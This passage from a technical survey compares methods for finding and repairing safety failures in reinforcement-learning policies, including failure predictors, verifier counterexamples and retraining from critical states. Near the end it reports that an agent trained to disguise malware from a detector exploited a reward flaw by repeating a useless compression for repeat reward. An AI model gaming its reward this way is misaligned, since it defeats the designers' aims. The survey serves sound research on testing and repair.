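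Once both versions have classified every state, their results must match. In these tasks, the ranking therefore found the same failures as random selection, but sooner.

Checking every important decision becomes too slow when there are millions of states. For Atari Skiing, which has about 2.2 million, Pranger and colleagues clustered the states whose rank exceeded 0.8. They then used targeted initialisation, starting the policy in a random 20% of the states in each cluster. If any test failed, they counted the whole cluster as unsafe; otherwise, they counted it as safe.

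Testing states in clusters averaging 25 states took as few as one-fifth as many tests as checking each state individually. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because one failure leads the method to mark more harmless states as unsafe and then do more testing around them. In these tests, the agent avoided trees and poles unless it started too close to one.

Clustering also removes the guarantee. If two of the 25 states in a cluster are unsafe and the tester tries five, the tester misses both about 63% of the time, and the method then classifies all 25 as safe.

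Pranger and colleagues connect the ranking to explainable AI, where highlighting important decisions is a common technique. At first, however, the ranking depends only on the task, so it is the same for every policy. It begins to reflect the policy once the method has looked up some of the policy's decisions. The most readable result is the final map of safe and unsafe regions, but a tester gets it after the search, so it can't guide the search.

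### Verification-guided falsification

Falsification is the deliberate search for counterexamples. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) starts this search from an explanation of the policy. The method builds a CAPS graph from recorded episodes and gives each node a learned estimate of future safety costs, as in xSRL. Nodes whose estimates exceed a risk threshold count as unsafe.

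Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then uses the graph to calculate the probability that the agent reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe node, instead of estimating that probability from simulated episodes. If the probability is too low, Storm returns a path through the graph as a counterexample. In Navigation 2, the obstacle task from the xSRL study, one such path led from the start to a node labelled "Agent has gone into the risk area".

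If Storm finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recorded episodes may have missed the dangerous situations. A second stage therefore searches beyond them:

1. Start from the recorded states with the highest risk estimates.
2. Measure how unfamiliar the current state and action are. Five networks turn them into lists of numbers, and strong disagreement between the networks suggests that the recordings contain little like them.
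3. If the state is familiar, change its variables slightly and measure again, up to a set number of times.
4. Record a violation if the risk estimate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, take the policy's action and repeat from step 2.

The changes in step 3 follow the gradient of the squared difference between two estimates of the return:

[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]²

where s′ is the next state. A large difference means that the agent's value estimates contradict each other, which often happens in states it has seldom visited.

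Le and colleagues compared this search with two others. One looks only for unfamiliar states. The other, DRLFuzz, is a fuzzing tool, which tests the policy on many automatically altered inputs. It is guided by estimated risk and doesn't account for what the recordings cover. Each search had 100 episodes in each of three tasks. Two of the tasks, Maze and Navigation 2, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the third, an agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes.

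Diversity in the table is the average distance between pairs of violating trajectories. Its scale differs between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Search with the most violations | Diversity, Le and colleagues | Diversity, DRLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Le and colleagues, 94 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Navigation 2 | Le and colleagues, 86 | 5.23 | 11.36 |
| Insulin dosing | DRLFuzz, 100 | 71.54 | 34.96 |

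In all three tasks, the search that found more violations found less varied ones. DRLFuzz was the fastest, taking about 2.5 seconds in Navigation 2. In the dosing task, its violations were an average distance of 5.8 from the recorded data, compared with more than 49 for the search by Le and colleagues. When they allowed up to 20 changes to a state, that distance rose to 534.

If an altered state is far from the data, the search may have found a new kind of failure or created a patient who couldn't exist. Step 3 changes the state as if it were a list of adjustable numbers. Le and colleagues don't report checking whether the policy could reach the altered states or whether another policy would have stayed safe there.

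The counts are also less reliable than they look, because the search records a violation when a risk network's estimate is high, not when a collision or dangerous glucose level is observed. The search also uses this network to choose starting states with high estimated risk, so it may record a violation after few or no steps. It is therefore not surprising that the first violation always came in the first episode. Running the policy from each flagged state and counting the collisions or dangerous glucose levels that follow would show how many of the 94 and 86 violations were real.

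### How much the explanation contributed

Most of the reported violations came from the search. Storm, which works directly on the explanation, found between 5 and 11 per task.

Le and colleagues varied the explanation in one experiment, replacing the CAPS graph with one built by k-means clustering. With this graph, Storm found two violations in Navigation 2 and none in the other tasks. They attribute the difference in results to the k-means graph's lower fidelity to the policy. In Navigation 2, the action shown for a node matched the policy's in over 83% of the CAPS nodes, compared with 60% for k-means. The figures were 51% and 36% in Maze, and 37% and 25% in insulin dosing.

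The experiment suggests that a better graph leads the model checker to more violations, but it doesn't measure how much the graph adds to the search. The search uses the graph only to help rank the starting states by risk, and the risk network can score single states without it. Le and colleagues could have measured the graph's contribution by running the search again with starting states ranked by the network alone. If the counts had stayed near 94 and 86, the graph would have added almost nothing to them.

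Le and colleagues also treat a violation found by Storm as proof that the policy is unsafe. But a graph that merges states and shows the wrong action in most of its nodes can't prove this, so the tester still has to run the policy along the path to check the violation.

Finding no violations with Storm is also weak evidence that a policy is safe. When Le and colleagues added a shield that replaced risky actions, Storm no longer found any violations in Maze or Navigation 2, but their own search still reported 63 and 57. They prove a limit on the probability that the two stages together miss an unsafe trajectory. The proof assumes that the risk network is accurate everywhere to within a fixed error, that the graph includes or flags every unsafe trajectory, and that the five networks recognise unfamiliar states. The experiments don't establish any of these assumptions.

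### Boundary states from a search of the game

A tester can also find dangerous states without looking at the policy. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) first have a program search for a route to the goal. The program tries one action after another, and whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries something else, until it finds a complete route.

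Some states on this route have a neighbour from which the program had to turn back. These are boundary states, where one choice leads towards the goal and another leads to disaster. If chance affects the outcomes, the program repeats every action often enough to see rare outcomes. It needs 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%.

Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues test a policy by replaying the route up to a boundary state and then letting the policy take over for 40 steps. They repeat each test ten times. A second set of tests starts a few steps before or after each boundary state, and a third tries every short combination of actions just before the boundary state.

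The tested agents played Super Mario Bros. and differed in the actions available to them. An agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed in about 10% of the tests from boundary states, and the agent with the most actions failed in about 38%. For that agent, tests that started near boundary states found failures that tests from the boundary states had not. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster.

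Across all agents and stages of training, agents with higher reward tended to have fewer failures (correlation −0.7), but there were exceptions. Among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

The starting states are the same for every agent, which makes agents easy to compare. The route continues beyond each boundary state, so safe play from there is possible, though it may take some luck if outcomes are partly random. But the tests cover only one route through a level. An agent that jumps onto a higher platform may face dangers that the route never passes.

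### Learning to predict failures

Uesato and colleagues use the agent's own training history to train a network that predicts failures. A finished agent may fail too rarely to provide examples, but earlier versions failed often, and probably in some of the same situations. The tester then samples many possible starting configurations and runs the agent on those with the highest predicted risk.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) replaces this method, which it calls sampling, with a search. Its tool, INDAGO, also trains a classifier on the configurations and outcomes of the training episodes. The paper calls this classifier a surrogate model, but it predicts the outcome of an episode, not the policy's actions. INDAGO then repeatedly changes a configuration to raise its predicted risk, and runs the agent only on the final version.

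In a parking task, a configuration consists of the target space, the car's starting position and heading, and the spaces that other cars occupy. INDAGO can choose changes to a configuration at random or by saliency. Saliency here is the gradient of the predicted risk with respect to each number in the configuration. If the gradient for the car's heading is the largest and is positive, INDAGO increases the heading. When it uses saliency, INDAGO therefore uses an explanation of the failure predictor rather than of the policy.

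INDAGO rejects impossible configurations, such as one with a parked car in the target space, which is meant to leave only those where the task can be solved. Across the parking, simulated humanoid and self-driving car tasks, it found 50% more failures than sampling did, and the failing configurations were more varied.

The classifier goes straight from a configuration to a prediction. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the rest of the training log as well, which records what happened at every step. They train a world model, a network that predicts how a situation develops. It predicts the agent's next action, the next observation, and whether the episode ends and in failure. From a new configuration, the model generates several complete episodes without running the simulator. The score of one generated episode is

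score = Σ P(the episode ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends at step t), summed over all steps t

and the average over several generated episodes is the configuration's predicted risk.

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on the same three tasks as INDAGO. They ran 50 configurations from each method in the simulator and counted only novel failures, where the training log didn't already list the configuration as failing. The table shows the best combination of predictor and search for DreamTest and for INDAGO. Both used groups of ten predictors, and the results are averages over ten runs.

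| Task | DreamTest | Best other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 of 50 | 11.2 of 50 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 of 50 | 17.6 of 50 |
| Self-driving car | 12.2 of 50 | 6.8 of 50 |

The difference for the humanoid wasn't statistically significant. In the parking task, 50 random configurations produced an average of 0.5 novel failures, and a fuzzing tool that uses no predictor did about as well. Failure predictors can find more than 20 times as many failures as random testing without explaining the policy. Beating random starts is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is useful to a tester who could train such a predictor.

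### Stale labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues found two problems in earlier evaluations of failure predictors, and both can affect explanations too.

A training log records whether the agent failed at a given point in its training, but the finished agent may behave differently. Rerunning the recorded configurations with the finished agent changed about 2% of the outcomes in the parking task, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for the self-driving car. These percentages understate how many recorded failures were out of date, because most recorded outcomes were passes. In the parking task, 71 of roughly 118 recorded failures became passes, as did nearly three in five for the humanoid and nearly two in five for the car.

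A decision tree fitted to the same log would have the same errors. Its branches might describe situations where the agent failed halfway through training but no longer fails. A tester can avoid this by rerunning the configurations with the finished policy before fitting the tree.

The second problem is that a search that starts from known failures may return them without useful changes, and they then count as discoveries. In the self-driving task, DreamTest found 12.2 novel failures by ranking freshly drawn configurations, but only 3.8 and 4.7 with two searches that started from recorded failures. Those searches used much of their budget on failures already in the log. An explanation of known failures could likewise lead a tester back to them.

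Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as different if any number differs after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny change to an old failure can count as new. To check for variety, they also grouped the novel failures by the agent's behavior, such as the car's path, using between 2 and 40 groups. DreamTest's failures covered the most groups at almost every setting.

### The methods side by side

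| Method | Information needed | What it searches | Readable result | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven testing | A full model of the environment and the policy's actions | Decisions, in order of their effect on safety | A map of safe and unsafe states | Without clustering, the policy is proved safe enough wherever the estimates settle the question, if the model is right |
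| Verification-guided falsification | Recorded episodes, safety costs and the agent's Q-values | A graph of the policy, then altered states with high risk | A labelled path from the graph, but only single states from the search | The graph and the risk network may both have missed the danger |
| Boundary-state tests | A simulator that can replay actions | States along one solved route | Places on the route where the agent fails | The agent coped with the dangers on that route |
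| Failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues | Outcomes of training episodes | Many random configurations | A list of failing configurations | The predictor may have ranked the dangerous ones too low |
| INDAGO | Outcomes of training episodes | Configurations changed step by step | A list of failing configurations | As above, or the search may have got stuck |
| DreamTest | Every step of the training episodes | Configurations, through generated episodes | A list of failing configurations | The generated episodes may have been wrong |

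Of these methods, only importance-driven testing can prove a policy safe when it finds no failures. The proof comes from the model of the environment rather than the ranking, so the version with random selection gives the same guarantee once it has classified every state. With the other methods, a tester who finds no failures would still have to run independent episodes to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

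The failure predictors return configurations without identifying what they have in common. If INDAGO finds 15 failing parking configurations, someone still has to notice that the car faces away from its space in most of them. A tester could fit a decision tree to the confirmed failures and some passes, as Zolfagharian and colleagues did after their genetic search. An explanation produced after the search helps describe the region that needs repair, but it doesn't help find the failures.

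### Has anyone compared the two approaches directly?

None of these studies compares a search guided by an explanation of the policy with the same search without the explanation. Le and colleagues come closest, since they compare their method with two others using the same number of episodes for each. But the three searches differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the results what the explanation contributed. Pranger and colleagues isolate the effect of their ranking, but they compare it only with random choices, not with a failure predictor. Xu and colleagues compare many predictors but include no method that explains the policy.

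Their results can't be combined either, because the budgets measure different things. A look-up in importance-driven testing is one query to the policy, while a test in the DreamTest study is a full run in the simulator. The methods also need different amounts of preparation. Failure predictors learn from a log that training has already produced, whereas a graph of the finished policy needs newly recorded episodes. If a tester has 1,000 episodes and uses 500 of them for recording, the explanation must lead to failures twice as fast in the other 500 to match what testing without it would find in all 1,000.

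A fair comparison would give explanation-guided tests and the alternative method the same total number of episodes and confirm every failure in the simulator. It would also exclude starting states where failure is unavoidable and repeats of known failures, and run the same search with and without the explanation.

The best argument for explanations is that they let people use knowledge that isn't in the training data, but a count of failures might still not show this benefit. Rupprecht and colleagues, for example, knew that real pedestrians sometimes walk into the road, and noticed that this danger was missing from the pictures they generated. A failure predictor trained on their driving agent's training log would have had few if any examples of it to learn from. To measure how often explanations help in this way, an experiment would have to record which failures each approach found that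 the other missed.

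## Retraining on the regions where the policy failed

When tests have confirmed that a policy fails in a region where it could have avoided failure, its developers can train it further, starting some of the training episodes from states in that region. They have to improve the policy's behavior there without making it worse elsewhere.

### Mixing failing starts with ordinary ones

A policy learns little from ordinary training about a region it rarely enters. The driving policy from the earlier example entered the wet bends in 50 of 10,000 ordinary episodes, so another 10,000 training episodes would give it only about 50 more attempts at them. If half of those episodes start in the bends, it gets about 5,000 attempts.

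The developers therefore replace the initial-state distribution with a mixture:

mixed distribution = (1 − p) × ordinary starts + p × starts in the failing regions

Before each training episode, the program chooses a failing region as the starting point with probability p and an ordinary start otherwise. If there are several failing regions, König and colleagues divide p equally among them, regardless of size, so large regions aren't chosen more often than small ones.

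With p = 1, the policy would never practise an ordinary start. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves its braking in bends also changes what it does on straight roads. Without ordinary episodes, nothing corrects the resulting loss of earlier skills, which is known as forgetting.

Cheng and colleagues show the effect in a case study for RICE, their method of retraining from critical states. The agent in the study edits a malicious program until a detector no longer recognises it. They trained the agent further in four ways and ran each version 500 times from ordinary starting states.

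| Further training | Evaded the detector |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8% |
| Ordinary starts only | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | 36.2% |
| Mixture of both | 58.4% |
| Mixture, with a reward for exploring | 68.2% |

The agent trained only from critical states succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began in those states. It learned to change the file's timestamp there, and it did almost nothing else even when it started from ordinary states. The original agent nearly always added bytes to the file, and the agent trained on the mixture used both edits.

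A good starting state is also some way before the violation, because the policy can't learn which action is better once failure is certain. If it is too far back, the policy may rarely reach the dangerous situation. König and colleagues tried going back 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps in CartPole and chose 10, which is a fifth of a second. A pole falls with little warning, but a cart heading for the end of the track may become impossible to save long before it gets there. A tester who has already found the last decision that could have prevented the failure in a run can start the training episodes just before that decision.

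### RICE: starting from states that an explanation picks out

RICE takes its starting states from an explanation, a mask network like the one in StateMask. It repeats four steps:

1. With probability p, run the original policy for one episode, find the state that the mask rates as most critical, and reset the simulator to it. Otherwise, use an ordinary start.
2. Run the policy in training from there.
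3. Add a bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
4. Update the policy with PPO, a common training algorithm that keeps each update small.

The bonus comes from two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict that list. The prediction error serves as the bonus because it is large in states the policy has seldom visited during training and shrinks as the policy visits them more. Without such a bonus, a policy that has settled into mediocre behavior may repeat it from the new starting states too.

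Cheng and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far the retrained policy can fall short of the best possible one, measured from ordinary starts:

shortfall ≤ ε / [p(1 − γ)²] × max d\*(s) / d̂(s), taken over all states s

Here ε is an upper bound on how much the retrained policy could still gain, on average, by improving a single action in the states it visits during training, and γ is the discount factor. d\*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s, and d̂(s) is how often s appears among the critical starts. The ratio is large if the best policy often visits some state that the critical starts rarely include.

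RICE claims that critical states give a smaller ratio, and so a tighter bound, than states picked at random from the policy's episodes. The argument makes the strong assumptions that the original policy already visits every state the best policy visits, and that a policy with a higher return matches the best policy's states more closely. The paper checks the second assumption only in a task with two states. The argument also assumes that random actions are never better on average than the policy's own, which is false at the fatal mistakes that a safety tester most wants to repair.

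The bound also can't explain why a mixture works. It is tightest at p = 1, because p is in the denominator, but in the experiments performance was low at both p = 0 and p = 1 and best at p = 0.25 and p = 0.5.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Cheng and colleagues compared RICE with other ways of continuing training on eight tasks, and also ran RICE with randomly chosen states instead of critical ones. The table shows results for five of the tasks. The malware scores are the percentage of evasion attempts that succeeded, and the other scores are rewards. Higher is better for both.

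| Task | Before | Ordinary starts | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

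RICE with critical states had the highest average in all eight tasks. It also beat Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, in which an existing policy plays the first part of an episode before the policy in training takes over. Training from critical states alone made the driving and network-defence policies worse.

The two columns on the right differ only in how RICE chose the states. In driving and network defence, random states did worse than ordinary continued training, while critical states did much better, so the explanation seems to have helped a good deal. For the hopping robot, the 15-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues also tried two other explanation methods on four simulated robots, and the results fell between those of random states and the mask.

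This is good evidence that an explanation can guide retraining, but Cheng and colleagues measured reward, not safety. They did not count violations from the critical states before or after retraining. They give one driving example, in which the car crossed two lanes under the original policy and hit another vehicle. The mask marked the lane change as critical, and the retrained policy reached the destination another way.

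A critical state may be one where the policy already acts perfectly, so training there achieves little. Counting the policy's failures from each critical state before retraining would show which of these states to remove from the mixture. RICE also helps little when the policy is very weak. In a version of Mountain Car, the original policy hardly left its starting position, so the mask had no useful states to pick out, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

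### VESPA: starting from a verifier's counterexamples

König and colleagues go further in checking the repaired policy. Their method, VESPA, works on policies that are themselves decision trees, and it alternates between proof and training:

1. Verify. The verifier takes all the ordinary starting states at once, as a box. The tree's conditions cut the box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier calculates where each piece goes in one step, and repeats this until some piece touches an unsafe state or the step limit is reached.
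2. Go back. From the unsafe part of each such piece, VESPA reverses the recorded actions to find the region the piece came from.
3. Retrain. Half of the new training episodes start in these regions and half in ordinary states.
4. Verify again. In CartPole, the new policy replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. Otherwise, VESPA discards it and trains the old one again with a different random seed.

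The calculated pieces can be slightly larger than the true sets of states, so the verifier may report a violation that can't happen. But if the model of the task is correct, the verifier can't miss a real violation within the steps it has checked.

König and colleagues measured what the counterexamples contribute by running the same loop with ordinary starts only. In CartPole, they ran each version 48 times, with a goal of 200 safe steps.

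| CartPole, mean over 48 runs | Before | With counterexamples | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The loop with counterexamples reached in two rounds the level that the loop with ordinary starts needed ten rounds to reach. By the end, though, ordinary starts had produced about three quarters of the same gain, so much of the improvement came from further training with the verifier rejecting bad results. The true gap may be wider, because the proofs stopped when the verifier ran out of memory, which happened in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the runs with ordinary starts. No policy was proved safe for all 200 steps.

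The fall in return shows a risk of retraining towards a narrow test. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training episodes ended at step 200, whereas the return counts up to 500 steps. A policy could therefore lose the ability to keep the pole up after step 200 without being penalised during retraining. The median return was still 492, so most of the loss came from a minority of policies that became much worse.

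In MountainCarContinuous, a policy counts as safe if it provably reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every ordinary start. None of the 12 original policies was safe. After at most five rounds, the loop had produced a safe policy in 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples and 46 of 60 with ordinary starts. Both versions succeeded in 42 matched pairs of runs, only the version with counterexamples succeeded in 11, and only the version without them succeeded in four. Even if the pairs were independent, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Here the return rose from 84 to 92.

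VESPA's regions come from a verifier rather than an explanation. A person could read the decision trees, but the method doesn't require it. The study therefore covers retraining and retesting but doesn't show that an explanation would find equally useful regions. The verifier also needs exact equations for the task and slows down as the number of state variables grows. Developers who have only a simulator can use the same mixture, but they have to replace the proof with test episodes.

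### Starting from violations seen in training or testing

Developers can also collect failing regions while the policy is still learning. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this after every violation. They draw a small box around the state one step before the violation, then merge it with any similar box already stored. Later episodes start in one of the boxes with probability ε, which has the same role as p. Because ε shrinks steadily during training, most episodes eventually begin from ordinary starting states.

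One step may be too late to avoid some violations. The method also assumes that states near a violation are dangerous. For a power grid, where a small change can have large effects, Marzari and colleagues stored the exact states instead of boxes.

The method was also added to algorithms that already penalise violations. With one of these algorithms, the share of training steps that broke the safety limit fell from 57% to 4% for a hopping robot and from 33% to zero for a running one. The share hardly changed for a robot finding its way around obstacles, from 46% to 44%. In the power grid, it rose from 44% to 59% because the agent kept restarting in an unstable grid. A higher share during training doesn't necessarily mean that the finished policy is less safe, since the method deliberately restarts the agent in difficult states.

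After training, Marzari and colleagues used a verifier to calculate what share of each of three collision-prone boxes would still lead the navigation policy to collide. The largest of the three shares fell from 0.59% to 0.22% with PPO but rose from 0.8% to 1% with another algorithm, TRPO. The boxes came from the training of the ε-retrain policies, so these policies may have been trained in the same places where they were later tested.

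Gros and colleagues choose the states where training starts based on the policy's measured performance. They later added evaluation stages to deep statistical model checking, and after each stage, training concentrates on the states where the policy did badly. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts a hazard analysis from systems engineering to reinforcement learning, and also uses checkpoints to feed the hazards it finds back into training.

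### Showing the policy a safe way through

A policy that starts in a difficult region may fail every time and never discover the right actions. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, give the policy examples of success instead of changing where its episodes start. They tested each policy in Super Mario Bros. from boundary states, as in the earlier search-based tests.

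A genetic algorithm had already produced many successful runs through each level. For every state where a test failed, Tappler and colleagues collected the segments of these runs that passed close to it. They then retrained the policy on a mixture of these segments and its own experience, raising the segments' share gradually from zero to half so that the training data didn't change abruptly. A successful run close to a failure suggests that the failure was avoidable.

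In Level 3, the first round of repair removed almost all the test failures, but the reward stayed low because the agent was now dying at a point that the tests didn't cover. Tappler and colleagues found this point from the episode lengths, added examples from that part of the level and repaired the policies again. The reward then rose, and test failures stayed rare.

In Level 4, the first round of retraining fixed most of the failures found earlier but caused new ones elsewhere, making the policies less safe overall. Simply training the original policy for another 15,000 episodes also tended to make it less safe. In both levels, counting only the old failures would have made the first round look like a success.

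### Letting users edit the explanation

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) provides the most direct route from an explanation to retraining. Users watched a program play a clone of Super Mario Bros., paused it where it went wrong, and asked why it had acted as it did or why it hadn't done something else. Each answer was a sentence with replaceable parts. One was roughly that the space ahead was clear and the enemy far away, so running right was safe and would make progress.

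The user could change the conditions, the action and the goal in that sentence. The system then retrained the policy as follows:

1. It built a small training environment from the situation and the conditions that the user had chosen.
2. It made the user's goal the only source of reward.
3. It began each attempt with the suggested action, then mostly followed the existing policy, with more random actions after each failure.
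4. Once the program had reached the goal three times, the system calculated a new policy and used it in every state that met the conditions.

The edited explanation therefore defined a region of states, and the repair applied to the whole region. Each repair took 5 to 30 seconds to compute.

Thirteen people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning tried the system on a level designed to make the program fail in three places. Twelve of them got the program through the level, spending an average of about 25 minutes on the three faults. Eight made every change they wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to remove the faults by adjusting the reward and training eight new policies, which took three to seven hours each. None of the new policies fixed all three faults.

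The study had no group that could make the same repairs without seeing the explanations, so the users may have succeeded mainly because they had all played the game, knew it, and could tell the program what to do. Finishing one level also doesn't show that the program became safer in other states that met the same conditions. A condition such as "an enemy is close behind" may apply in places the user never thought of, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that repairs with conflicting goals can cause unwanted behaviour where their conditions overlap.

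### Testing the repaired policy

Retraining that fixes failures in one region can make the policy slightly worse elsewhere, and even a slight increase can cancel the gain. The driving policy fails in 10 of 10,000 ordinary episodes, and 4.5 of those failures happen in the wet bends. Suppose retraining lowers the failure rate in the bends from 9% to 1%, which prevents four failures. If it also raises failures elsewhere from 5.5 to 9.5 in 10,000 episodes, the policy is no safer than before.

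This loss is hard to detect in ordinary episodes. A tester would need about 74,000 of them with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.5 to 9.5 failures in 10,000. Starting episodes in other difficult regions can reveal the loss much sooner.

The repaired policy may also enter the region more or less often than the old one. If it learns to take the bends safely at higher speed, it may approach more of them fast, so the old figure of 50 entries in 10,000 episodes no longer applies.

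A separate danger arises if training begins from the 18 states in which the old policy failed and the tester then reuses them. A perfect result may then only mean that the policy has learned what to do in those states. The tester has to keep some starting states out of training or draw new ones afterwards. If the policy fails in any of these and the developers train on them too, the next test needs new starting states again.

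| Episodes to run after retraining | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| New starts inside the repaired region | The policy learned only the starts used in training |
| Starts just outside the region | The failures moved across its boundary |
| Regions repaired or passed earlier | The policy forgot how to handle them |
| Ordinary starts, run for their full length | The return or overall failure rate got worse, or the policy enters the region more often |

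Tappler and colleagues keep the old failing states in the repair set when they add new ones, which helps protect earlier repairs. The tester needs a new explanation after retraining, because a tree or graph of the old policy may no longer describe the retrained policy.

Running both policies from the same starts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old policy fails from 18 of 200 new starts in the bends and the new one fails from five. These totals don't show whether the new policy fails where the old one was safe. If the new policy fixed 15 of the old failures but added two new ones, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The two new failures are still worth examining, because they may belong to a part of the region that the retraining made worse.

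A real improvement after retraining may come from the extra training rather than the choice of starting states. To check this, developers can give another copy of the old policy the same amount of training from ordinary starting states, as König and colleagues did. To test whether the explanation helped in choosing the states, they can train a further copy from randomly chosen states that the policy has visited, as Cheng and colleagues did. Each version needs several training runs, since two runs with the same settings can produce policies that fail in different places.

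### Repair without retraining

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and replace its action in certain states. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) ask a large language model for a safer action in states that lead to a violation, and use its answer instead of the policy's choice. Shields and the rules that LEGIBLE enforces work similarly.

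The network's weights stay the same, so it keeps everything it learned. Developers can undo the change by deleting the rule, and they don't need to pay for more training. These are strong advantages when there are few faulty states and developers know the right action.

However, a replacement action may take the policy into a state it would not otherwise have reached, and it may fail from there. Jain and colleagues found that correcting a single decision is often not enough, so the rule may have to cover every state along the way to safety. A rule that lists exact states also doesn't cover neighbouring ones, and a rule for a whole box of states may replace good actions too. The changed policy therefore needs the same tests as a retrained one.

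Some faults lie outside the network, for example in the reward function. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the malware agent often compressed the same file several times in a row. It received a similar reward each time, but their mask rated only the first compression as important. They inspected the reward function and found that it compared the detector's current score with its score at the start of the episode, not at the previous step, so the agent could earn the same reward again by repeating a useless compression.

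They corrected this, tripled the rewards for intermediate steps and trained a new agent. The new agent evaded the detector in 72.0% of runs, compared with 42.2% under the old reward and 57.5% after retraining with RICE. Here the explanation was more useful for finding an error in the reward than for choosing where to start training episodes.
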